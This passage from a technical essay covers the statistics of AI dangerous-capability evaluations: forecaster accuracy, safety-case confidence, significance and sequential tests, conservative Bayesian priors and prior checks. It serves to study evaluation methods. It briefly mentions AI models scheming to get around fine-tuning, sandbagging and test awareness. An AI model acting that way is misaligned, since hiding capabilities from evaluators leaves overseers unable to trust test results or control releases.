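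Suppose the organisers ask ten such questions. For one expert, the true answer is below the low estimate once, between low and middle four times, between middle and high four times, and above the high estimate once. This expert's calibration score is 0.83. For a second expert, two answers are between low and middle, four are between middle and high, and four are above the high estimate, which gives a score of 0.006. The first expert therefore gets more than a hundred times the weight of the second, unless the second's ranges are far narrower.

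Ten questions are very little evidence for such a large difference, and the method assumes that people who do well on the known questions will do well on the unknown one. For dangerous AI capabilities, the organisers could use past forecasts of benchmark scores and trial results, but the choice of past questions would change who scores best.

### What experts have got wrong

Several groups have compared forecasts of AI capabilities with what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had no more than a few years' experience in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament among 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*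 reports a survey from late 2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial with novices, which Hong and colleagues later published.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, in 2025 | 62% (median) | 82% | Epoch AI |
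| Will OpenAI raise its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to High in 2025? | 30% (median) | Yes | Epoch AI |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Yes | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Best score on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
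| Novices with AI models who complete three core laboratory tasks | 27% (median) | 5.2% | Parry and colleagues |

A 30% forecast for something that then happens is not necessarily a mistake, and many of the forecasts for 2025 were good. The median forecast was almost exactly right for a test of machine-learning research and a very hard mathematics benchmark, and too high for a well-known coding benchmark. Forecasters most clearly underestimated capability on the cybersecurity and biology questions, the two closest to dangerous capabilities. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI thinks they failed to extend existing trends and expected developers to avoid reporting alarming results. They also doubted that AI models could help non-experts much with biological weapons.

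The 33% programming score also came from a small sample, five problems out of 15, as a commenter on the survey pointed out. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the success rate is 15% to 59%, so the true rate was very probably above the forecast of 14%, but perhaps not by much.

In the laboratory trial, by contrast, forecasters overestimated how much AI models would help novices. They expected the success rate to rise from 12% without AI to 27% with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between the forecaster groups are uncertain because the groups were small.

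Experts therefore tended to underestimate how well AI models would do on tests, and later overestimated how much the models would help people in a laboratory. Cooke's weights would depend on which kind of question the organisers picked. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred on four AI benchmarks, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Benchmark questions would give the experts more weight, while the laboratory trial would give more to the superforecasters. The trial, though only one, is the closer match for a prior on whether a model helps novices make a weapon.

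Past accuracy may not be much of a guide to forecasters' longer-term judgements either. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Where earlier models show a clear trend, evaluators should probably start from it and use experts to decide how far to widen the range around it.

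### From a capability to a risk

Experts can also estimate how much harm a capability would cause if a model had it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. The experts then estimated the risk again, assuming that AI models had gained particular capabilities.

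| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, and the institute thought AI models had probably also reached another capability on its list.

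The estimates imply that experts thought this improbable. Someone who put the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk given the capability at 1.5%, could not consistently have given the capability more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. This reasoning holds for one person's estimates and only roughly for medians. On learning about o3, that person should have raised the overall estimate to about 1.5% or explained why the test result meant less than they had assumed.

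Later forecasts do not show such a rise. Parry and colleagues began working on their survey after August 2025, and the median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because they surveyed a different panel and also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars in damage. Still, it suggests that experts' answers to conditional questions may be a poor guide to what they will believe once the condition is met. A prior built from such answers needs checking against what the experts say afterwards.

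The results of the laboratory trial led some people to change their estimates of the risk. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates moved closer together after they had seen the results and each other's forecasts. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%.

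Parry and colleagues also looked separately at the 15 most accurate forecasters. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. Selecting experts by performance nearly halved the estimate, although Parry and colleagues admit that the cut-off at the top fifth was arbitrary.

### Adding up confidence in a safety case

Some safety researchers want developers to present their conclusions as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Each claim rests on evidence or on further claims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ask how to put a probability on the conclusion, using Assurance 2.0, a method from other safety-critical industries. Their example is an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

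The method distinguishes a well-supported claim from one that the assessor already believed. One of its measures of evidence is the posterior probability of the claim minus the prior probability. A safety case that reported this difference would show readers how little ten failures had added to the sceptical analyst's confidence.

To get a probability for the whole argument, an assessor has to combine the probabilities of its parts. If the parts are independent and all of them must be true, the assessor can multiply them. A more cautious method adds up the doubts:

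confidence ≥ 1 − Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Barrett and colleagues worked through a seven-part fragment of their case, which claims that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. If an assessor is 90% confident in each part, multiplying the probabilities gives 48% confidence in the fragment, while subtracting the summed doubts from 100% gives 30%. To be 95% confident in the fragment, the assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in every part under either method. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable system.

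These figures are multiplied together, as the flat priors on the ten stages of an attack are. Splitting a claim into more parts lowers the result, so a thorough argument can score lower than a careless one. Multiplying also gives the wrong answer if the parts share a cause of failure, such as an underfunded safety team. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim would help, since the claim could still hold if one of them failed.

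Barrett and colleagues tried getting the probabilities for the parts from a language model. They ran a Delphi exercise with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each assigned the role of an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. After each round, the copies received a summary of all the answers, and the exercise stopped when the answers were close enough or after five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than those of the human forecasters.

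Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about possible weaknesses in the cyber safety case. The panel gave a 71% probability that cyber risks would outpace monitoring and a 66% probability that evaluators under pressure would bias their tasks. In ten repetitions, the answers usually varied by only four to seven percentage points. They see this as an advantage of the method because anyone can reproduce the result.

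Agreement among fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people, because the copies have the same training and are likely to share the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues also gave more weight to copies whose answers stayed the same from round to round, rather than weighting by past accuracy as Cooke's method does. The panel put the chance that models scheme to get around fine-tuning at only 19%, but GPT-4o-mini's knowledge ended in October 2023, before most of the research on sandbagging and test awareness.

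Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, and they do not claim to have solved the problem. They found that the main benefit of trying was that it made people look for doubts they would otherwise have missed. They also warn that developers who write safety cases for their own systems have a motive to find them safe, and they recommend bringing in outsiders whose job is to find the flaws.

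## What can be claimed when no single prior can be justified?

Even after considering evidence from earlier models and experts, evaluators may have several defensible priors that lead to different conclusions. They can then use a significance test, which needs no prior, or conservative Bayesian inference, in which they state only the beliefs they can defend and report the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs.

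### A test that needs no prior

Suppose evaluators want to claim that a system's success rate is below a limit p. A significance test starts from the opposite assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the rate is p or higher. Under that assumption, the probability of n independent failures in a row is at most (1 − p)^n. If this is 5% or less, the evaluators reject the null hypothesis and claim at the 95% level that the rate is below p. They therefore need

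n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, this gives the 299 failures mentioned earlier. The lowest limit that ten failures support is 26%. The evalstats package, which Arawjo (2026) describes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, would not report that limit because it gives no statistics for fewer than 15 results.

Lower limits need proportionally more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 2,995 trials for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Kaur also checked eight widely used sets of safety tests, in which each trial is a single prompt. Seven were large enough for the 1% limit, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, was too small for 0.1%.

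These counts assume independent trials, but test designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond similarly to similar prompts. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274, too few for the 1% limit. Kaur also warns that if an expert makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, they count as one trial.

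The test can also fail systems that are below the limit. A system with a true success rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing by completing 299 trials without a success, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. The test's power is the probability that a system below the limit passes. Evaluators can raise it by running more trials and allowing an occasional success. With 473 trials and one success allowed, passing still supports "below 1%" at the 95% level, and a system with a rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time.

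### Stopping early

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) presents exact versions of this test and a sequential one, in which evaluators check the results after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The paper reports that the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, with the same guarantees.

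Their method builds on the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific success rates, say 1% and 0.1%. Each failure is slightly more probable under the lower rate, so it multiplies the likelihood ratio in that rate's favour by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each success divides the ratio by ten. If the evaluators claim "below 1%" only when the ratio reaches 20, they will make that claim wrongly at most 5% of the time. Reaching 20 takes 332 failures in a row, 30% fewer than the 473 trials above. If an early success makes the ratio very low, they can stop testing early without making the claim.

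Even with sequential testing, ten attempts can't support a claim that a system's success rate is below 1%. If a rule allowed the claim after only 100 straight failures, a system with a 1% success rate would pass at least 37% of the time. Any rule with a 5% error rate therefore needs at least 299 failures before it can support the claim. Sequential testing saves attempts relative to larger tests that tolerate some successes.

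Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well have lacked the capability, but the tests were too small to show it at the level the policy required.

### What a passed test leaves open

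The "95%" means that at least 95% of systems at or above the limit would fail the test. It is not the probability that a particular system is below the limit, and an analyst still needs a prior to calculate that.

Suppose a system's success rate is either 1% or 0.1%, and it has just failed 299 times in a row. An analyst who gave the higher rate a 10% probability beforehand would now give it 0.7%. One who started at 50% would now give it 6.3%, and one who started at 90% would give it 38%. All three can truthfully report that the results rule out a 1% success rate at the 95% confidence level.

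A report can give the likelihood ratio between two stated rates, as Kaur recommends, so that readers can multiply it by their own prior odds. If a model fails all 520 attempts at a task, the ratio favours a success rate of 0.5% over 1% by almost 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. The result is therefore good evidence about rates near 1% but very weak evidence about rates near 0.1%.

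### The null hypothesis sets the burden of proof

When there are few trials, whichever side has to reject the null hypothesis will probably fail, so the choice of null hypothesis usually decides the outcome. Suppose a system fails all ten attempts at a dangerous task. A developer who has to reject the hypothesis that the success rate is at least 1% cannot do so, and has not shown that the system is safe. The same result also leaves a regulator unable to reject the hypothesis that the rate is at most 1%, and so unable to show that the system is dangerous. Even one success in ten would not be enough for the regulator, because a system with a 1% success rate succeeds at least once in ten attempts 9.6% of the time.

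People disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that models are dangerous. He points out that passing a test does not prove this, since a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a non-expert make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", which they say is common practice in high-risk sectors. *Affirmative safety* (2024) similarly proposes that developers should have to show that certain risks are below thresholds set by a regulator.

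If missing a dangerous capability is much worse than restricting a harmless system, there is a good case for putting the burden of proof on developers. But if the only acceptable evidence were a significance test, a developer that could run only ten long trials could never show that its model met a 1% limit, however weak the model was, so the requirement would amount to a ban. *Affirmative safety* avoids this by also accepting evidence about a model's internals, its training, and the developer's security and emergency planning. A prior can take this evidence into account, unlike a significance test on the trial results.

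Trials with human participants usually start from the null hypothesis that AI makes no difference, which puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a danger. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise how researchers use null-hypothesis tests. They argue that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and recommend that trials have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

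That would require large trials if the effect of concern is modest. A trial would need about 80 people in each group, roughly the size of the one by Hong and colleagues, to detect a rise in novices' success from 5% to 25%, and about 720 in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. Even then, the recommendation sets both error rates at 5%. If missing a danger is the worse error, its rate should be the lower of the two.

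Vaccaro and colleagues also reject "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers choose the largest acceptable effect in advance and must show that the true effect is smaller. If we treat the interval reported by Hong and colleagues, 0.74 to 2.62, as a confidence interval, it rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling, so the trial would pass with a fivefold limit and fail with a twofold one. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to register their plans before collecting data, because such trials can influence whether a model is released and can expose methods that others could misuse.

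The burden of proof also determines whether a strict correction for multiple tests is cautious. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt, divides the 5% error rate by the number of capabilities tested. With ten capabilities, each claim of "below 1%" would need 528 failures instead of 299, making it harder for developers to declare any one capability absent. When the null hypothesis is that AI makes no difference, the same correction makes dangers harder to establish. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend using lenient corrections for human trials and reporting the uncorrected results too.

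### The worst prior that fits a stated belief

Conservative Bayesian inference comes from work on safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants. The assessor can specify only part of a prior, for example that, given what they know about the system, they are 80% sure its success rate is 0.1% or lower. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim being assessed.

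Write x for the unknown success rate, p for the limit in the claim, and θ for the assessor's probability that x is at most some lower rate ε. After n failures, the probability of the claim is the prior weight on rates up to p, with each rate weighted by its likelihood (1 − x)^n, divided by the same sum over all rates. The worst prior makes the part that supports the claim as small as possible and the rest as large as possible:

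1. The assessor has put a probability of θ on rates from 0 to ε. Within that range, ε makes n failures least probable, so the worst prior puts all of θ there. This contributes θ(1 − ε)^n.
2. The remaining 1 − θ can go anywhere above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above p.
3. Above p, the rates most likely to produce n failures are the lowest ones. The worst prior therefore puts the remaining probability just above p, where it contributes (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n.

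The lowest confidence in the claim that fits the assessor's statement is therefore

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table applies this to a claim that the success rate is at most 1%, with ε at 0.1%.

| Stated probability that the rate is at most 0.1% | Confidence in "at most 1%" after 10 failures | After 100 failures | Failures needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 21.5% | 569 |
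| 50% | 52.3% | 71.2% | 326 |
| 80% | 81.4% | 90.8% | 173 |
| 90% | 90.8% | 95.7% | 83 |

An assessor who starts with 80% confidence gains only 1.4 percentage points from ten failures. That assessor needs 173 failures to reach 95% confidence, compared with 299 for the significance test. An assessor who starts below about 56% needs more than 299. The method can therefore require less testing than a significance test, but only when the assessor has good reason to expect a low rate.

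As an assessor adds justified statements about the prior, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian result, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Under the sceptical Beta(1, 99) prior, ten failures raised the probability of a rate below 1% from 63.0% to 66.6%. If the sceptic can justify only the 63.0% figure, the worst case after ten failures is still 63.0%. Adding that prior's 9.4% probability for rates below 0.1% raises the worst case to 63.4%. Most of the small gain under the full prior therefore came from the rest of its shape, which an analyst may have chosen because it makes the arithmetic easy.

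### What the method requires of self-driving cars

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars. Each mile is a trial, and a fatal crash corresponds to a successful attack. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues asked how far a self-driving car would have to drive without a fatality to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe.

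A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used a significance test to arrive at 275 million miles. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor would need 69 million miles if already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if 10% sure.

Neither assessor could conclude that the car was more than a hundred times safer, however many miles it drove. Neither has said how the probability is spread below that level, so the worst prior puts all of it exactly at that level. Likewise, an AI evaluator who states only how likely the rate is to be at or below 0.1% can't use the method to claim a limit of 0.01%, even after a million failures.

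Zhao and colleagues also extended the method to records that include some crashes. With one fatality, supporting a claim of about 0.4 fatalities per 100 million miles takes 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior, but 3.88 billion under the conservative method with a 90% prior belief. A crash is very improbable for a nearly perfect car, so the worst prior now puts that 90% at the lowest crash rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this rate at one crash per thousand trillion miles, to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a motorway.

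If an AI evaluator does not state a lowest possible rate, one success in a thousand attempts leaves zero guaranteed confidence that the rate is even below 50%. This absurd result arises because the worst prior can put θ on a rate of exactly zero, which a single success rules out. To use the method after a success, the evaluator has to state further beliefs, such as how low the rate could be if it is not zero.

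The method can also show how much old tests still count after a system changes. Suppose the 90% assessor has seen the first version of a car complete its 69 million miles, and the developer then updates the car. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did, because the assessor has no direct belief about the new version's safety.

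If the assessor thinks there is at most a 10% chance that the new version is no worse than the old one, the miles driven by the old version guarantee no confidence in the new one. AI evaluators could easily be in that position, because new models are usually more capable.

### How pessimism can make a system look safer

Zhao and colleagues warn that an analyst can reach optimistic conclusions by skipping these calculations and assuming, out of caution, that if the system is dangerous, it is very dangerous. This can happen because the worst prior for one question is not the worst for another. Salako and Muhammad call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute".

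For example, the assessor who is 80% sure that the success rate is at most 0.1% might see the system fail ten times. The table shows three ways to assign the other 20% of the probability. Each is the worst choice for one of the three questions, and that question's answer is in bold.

| Where the other 20% goes | Probability that the rate is at most 1% | Probability that the next 100 attempts all fail | Average success rate |
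|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1% | **81.4%** | 80.5% | 0.27% |
| 2.6% | 83.7% | **76.9%** | 0.51% |
| 9.9% | 91.8% | 83.1% | **0.90%** |

The last row assumes that a dangerous system would succeed about one time in ten, which makes it look the most pessimistic. It is the right choice for an assessor who wants a cautious estimate of the average rate. But a system that dangerous would probably have succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so ten failures make it much less likely that the system is that dangerous. The analyst ends up 91.8% confident that the rate is at most 1%, although the stated belief guarantees only 81.4% confidence.

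Evaluators therefore have to decide which quantity matters before they look for the worst prior. If they are worried about an attacker who can try a hundred times, the middle column is more relevant than the probability of being below a 1% limit.

The method also protects only against a wrong prior, not a wrong model of the trials. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that small departures from independence can have a large effect on conservative results. In capability evaluations, the most obvious departure is that trials share the same elicitation. If, as in the earlier example, there is a 50% chance that this elicitation is inadequate, 173 failures give only 86% confidence instead of the intended 95%.

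### Where the stated belief comes from

The most serious objection is that somebody still has to supply θ. The claim requires 173 failures if θ is 80% but none if θ is 95%, because the assessor then already has the required confidence. A sufficiently confident developer could therefore make the claim without any testing.

The number of failures needed also depends on ε. It rises from 173 to 310 if the assessor is 80% sure that the rate is at most 0.5%, instead of 0.1%. The assessor has to justify the confidence level and ε together.

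Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that later proved to be as safe as intended, and then lowering that figure to allow for weaknesses in the data. For cars, they place most hope in simple backup systems that can stop the vehicle. These need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods.

Such support is harder to find for the belief that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. Developers do not design a model to be unable to carry out cyberattacks the way engineers design a backup brake to work, and capabilities have mostly risen from earlier models to later ones. The best support might be the model's failure at easier tasks that the attack requires. Even then, the assessor would have to judge how often models that fail those tasks can still carry out the whole attack.

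The method still makes the disagreement easier to examine. Other experts can dispute a claim like "I am 80% sure that this model succeeds in at most one attempt in a thousand", but few people could say what is wrong with Beta(0.02, 1.98). The method does not determine who should make the claim.

### Caution belongs in the decision

Winkler and colleagues advised applying caution when making the decision rather than when setting the prior. For example, an evaluator who fears missing a dangerous capability could state how harmful each kind of mistake would be instead of raising the capability's prior probability.

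Suppose that releasing a dangerous system without extra safeguards would cost 19 times as much as restricting a harmless one. Let q be the posterior probability that the system is dangerous. Releasing it has an expected cost of 19q, and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − q. Restriction is the better choice when

19q > 1 − q

which means whenever q is above 5%. More generally, if a missed danger costs L times as much as a needless restriction, the cut-off is 1/(1 + L). Kaur uses the same rule to work out how much testing a release needs. If L is 100 and the two hypotheses start out equally probable, a developer needs 915 failures to decide between rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 to decide between 0.1% and 0.05%.

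The rule can settle a decision even when analysts disagree about the probability. Suppose a system counts as dangerous if its success rate is above 1%. After ten failures, the probability of danger is 89.5% under the uniform prior and 33.4% under the sceptical one. Both are far above the 5% threshold, so both analysts should restrict the system. The sceptic would release it only if a missed danger were less than about twice as bad as a needless restriction. A Beta(0.02, 1.98) prior allows release because it gives a 3.4% probability of danger after the test, but it gave a probability of only 7.0% before the test.

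Adding caution to the prior as well would count it twice. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 3% chance that a system is dangerous, but reports 10% to be careful. Under the 5% rule, the developer restricts the system, although the evaluator's real belief and the agreed costs favour releasing it. Nobody reading the report could tell that this had happened. An evaluator who thinks the rule is too lenient should argue for a higher cost ratio, which others can debate.

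Conservative Bayesian inference also builds caution into the prior, but openly. Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior does not represent what the assessor believes, so its result is best reported as one end of a range. For the assessor who is 80% sure that the rate is at most 0.1%, the probability of danger after ten failures could be as high as 18.6%, or as low as zero if the remaining 20% of the probability lies entirely between 0.1% and 1%. That range includes the 5% cut-off, so the assessor's stated belief does not settle the decision. A decision-maker could restrict the system for now because of the worst case. Another 163 failures would bring the top of the range below 5%.

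## How can a prior be checked before and after the results arrive?

Others can at least partly test an assessor's claim to be 80% sure that a success rate is at most 0.1%, or a full prior that an analyst writes down. Some checks need only the prior and the test plan, so evaluators can run them before the first attempt. The other checks compare the prior with the results.

### Simulating the results in advance

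Experts can judge the results that a prior predicts, even though few people can judge a prior such as Beta(1, 99) by looking at it. In a prior predictive check, evaluators draw a success rate from the prior, simulate the planned test at that rate, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes three steps: choose a simple summary of the results, decide which values of it are plausible, and see whether the simulated values fall in that range. Experts should choose the plausible range before they see the simulations, because seeing them first might influence the choice.

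For ten attempts, the obvious summary is the number of successes. Under a Beta(1, b) prior, the probability of at least k successes in n attempts is a product of k fractions:

n/(b + n) × (n − 1)/(b + n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1)/(b + n − k + 1)

| Prior | No successes in ten | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 72.7% |
| The expert's prior from earlier, Beta(1, 34) | 77.3% | 18.0% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
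| Sceptical, Beta(1, 99) | 90.8% | 8.4% | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| Beta(0.02, 1.98) | 96.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The uniform prior makes ten successes as probable as none, which few people who know the attack would accept. Under the sceptical prior, three or more successes would occur in about one in 1,750 evaluations. Someone who remembers that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on AISI's simulated network might find that probability too low.

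*Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) recommends that a prior leave some probability on results that are extreme but plausible. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) applies a similar rule to 1,000 simulated data sets, whose results should be more spread out than the historical ones but exclude values that seem implausibly high. Allowing a wider spread than in past results suits new AI models, which often do better than their predecessors.

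This check would have shown that the flat priors on the ten stages of an attack together imply a strong assumption that the whole attack will fail. In 99.1% of evaluations simulated from those priors, none of the ten attempts completes the attack.

But two priors can predict similar results and still give the claim different probabilities. The last two priors in the table both put the probability of ten failures above 90%, yet they give "below 1%" prior probabilities of 63.0% and 93.0%. The check also cannot correct the experts' own mistakes. If they wrongly believe that the attack is beyond current models, they will approve a prior that reflects that belief.

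### How many trials is the prior worth?

Evaluators should also state the prior's concentration, so that readers can compare it with the number of real trials. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, show that different methods of converting a prior into an equivalent number of trials can disagree. Their own method equates the sceptical prior to 100 trials if the unknown is the log-odds of success, but to one trial if the unknown is the success rate. A reader who saw only the one-trial figure would badly underestimate that prior's effect on the posterior mean.

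A prior is also worth that many trials only if it is roughly right. *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability* (2025) finds that when the prior mean is wrong, a higher concentration does more harm. Suppose we update the sceptical prior with the results of ten attempts. If the true success rate is 1%, the posterior mean is as accurate, by mean squared error, as the observed rate from about 1,210 attempts. If the true rate is 30%, it is only as accurate as the observed rate from three attempts, so the observed rate from all ten would be more accurate.

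*Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2020) distinguishes how much information a prior contains from how much it affects a particular analysis. Evaluators can state how much information the prior contains before the test, but its effect depends on the results.

### Simulating the decision

Evaluators can work out how often a given combination of prior, test and decision rule would lead to a wrong decision. They fix a true success rate, simulate the test many times, apply the rule to each result, and count the mistakes.

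In the earlier example, a system is dangerous if its success rate is above 1%, and the developer restricts it whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5%. The table shows how often each of three procedures would clear a system in this example.

| True success rate | Uniform or sceptical prior, 10 attempts | Beta(0.02, 1.98), 10 attempts | Sceptical prior, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (harmless) | 0% | 99.0% | 81.9% |
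| 2% (dangerous) | 0% | 81.7% | 1.8% |
| 5% (dangerous) | 0% | 59.9% | Under 0.01% |
| 20% (dangerous) | 0% | 10.7% | Under 0.01% |

With the uniform or the sceptical prior, the developer would restrict the system even if it failed all ten attempts, so it would do better to save the money or run a longer test. The Beta(0.02, 1.98) prior clears any system that fails all ten, including most systems with a 5% success rate. A test of 200 attempts with the sceptical prior works much better, although a system with a success rate just above the 1% limit would still pass 13% of the time.

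Evaluators should simulate fixed success rates, as here, rather than draw the rates from their own prior. A prior that makes dangerous systems rare also makes errors rare in the simulation. Under Beta(0.02, 1.98), for example, only 3.4% of the cleared systems would be dangerous.

Kher and colleagues tested their method on 100 simulated prompts with known success rates, estimating how many had a rate above 95%. The method quickly classified prompts that never succeeded as below the threshold, but took much longer to classify prompts that always succeeded as above it. A developer who planned a test without such a simulation might stop too early to show that a safeguard works.

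A simulation includes only the faults that someone puts into it. If there were a 50% chance that every run lacked a necessary tool, the procedure with 200 attempts would clear a system with a 20% success rate about half the time, instead of almost never.

### Were the results surprising?

Now suppose that the sceptic's system succeeds in three of its ten attempts. Under Beta(1, 99), the probability of three or more successes is

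10/109 × 9/108 × 8/107 = 0.057%

Statisticians call this prior–data conflict. The usual measure, which Evans and Moshonov proposed in 2006, adds up the predicted probabilities of all results no more probable than the one observed. In this example, those results are three to ten successes.

A surprising result may also mean that the trials were not alike, and *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) recommends checking for this first. If ten identical trials produced three successes, the chance that all three came in the last three runs would be only 1 in 120. Perhaps someone repaired a tool after the seventh run, in which case the seven earlier failures are poor evidence about the system.

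If the trials seem sound, the sceptic's posterior is a problem. Its mean is 3.6%, and its 95% credible interval, 1.0% to 7.8%, excludes the observed 30%. The sceptic would give a 0.4% probability that the success rate exceeds 10%, while an analyst with the uniform prior would give 98.1%. The sceptic's interval is narrow and shows no sign of the conflict between the prior and the data. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) notes that conjugate priors, a convenient class that includes the Beta prior, are known for being insensitive to such conflicts.

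One remedy is to rank several priors from strongest to weakest before the test, then move to the next whenever the results conflict with the current one. Suppose the evaluators count anything below 5% as a conflict.

| Prior | Predicted chance of three or more successes | Estimated rate after three in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.06% | 3.6% |
| Beta(1, 34) | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 12.4% | 20.0% |

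They would stop at Beta(1, 9). Fixing the list and the cut-off before the results arrive matters because an analyst who picked a replacement prior afterwards could pick one that gives the estimate they want.

Finding no conflict between the prior and the results is much weaker evidence about the prior than finding one. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference with a Dirichlet prior* (2017) shows that a uniform prior can never conflict with a count of successes, because it makes every count equally probable. The sceptical prior passes the check after ten failures in ten attempts, since that is the result the prior makes most probable. Even if the true rate were 5%, five times the prior mean, the system would succeed two or more times in only 8.6% of ten-attempt evaluations, so the check would usually miss the error.

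AISI's results show that checking a prior against new results can miss a large change. The older Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. An analyst who updated a uniform prior on that result would have given the newer version a 14% chance of succeeding in at least six of ten. It succeeded in six, so the check would not have flagged a conflict even though the observed success rate had doubled.

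### Repeating the analysis under other priors

In a sensitivity analysis, evaluators repeat the calculation under a stated range of reasonable priors. For the ten failures, the probability that the success rate is below 1% ranges from 10.5% (uniform) to 96.6% (Beta(0.02, 1.98)) under the priors discussed so far. But under all of them, the rate has at least a 95% probability of being below 24%. A report can state the 24% limit without much qualification and say that the 1% claim depends on the prior.

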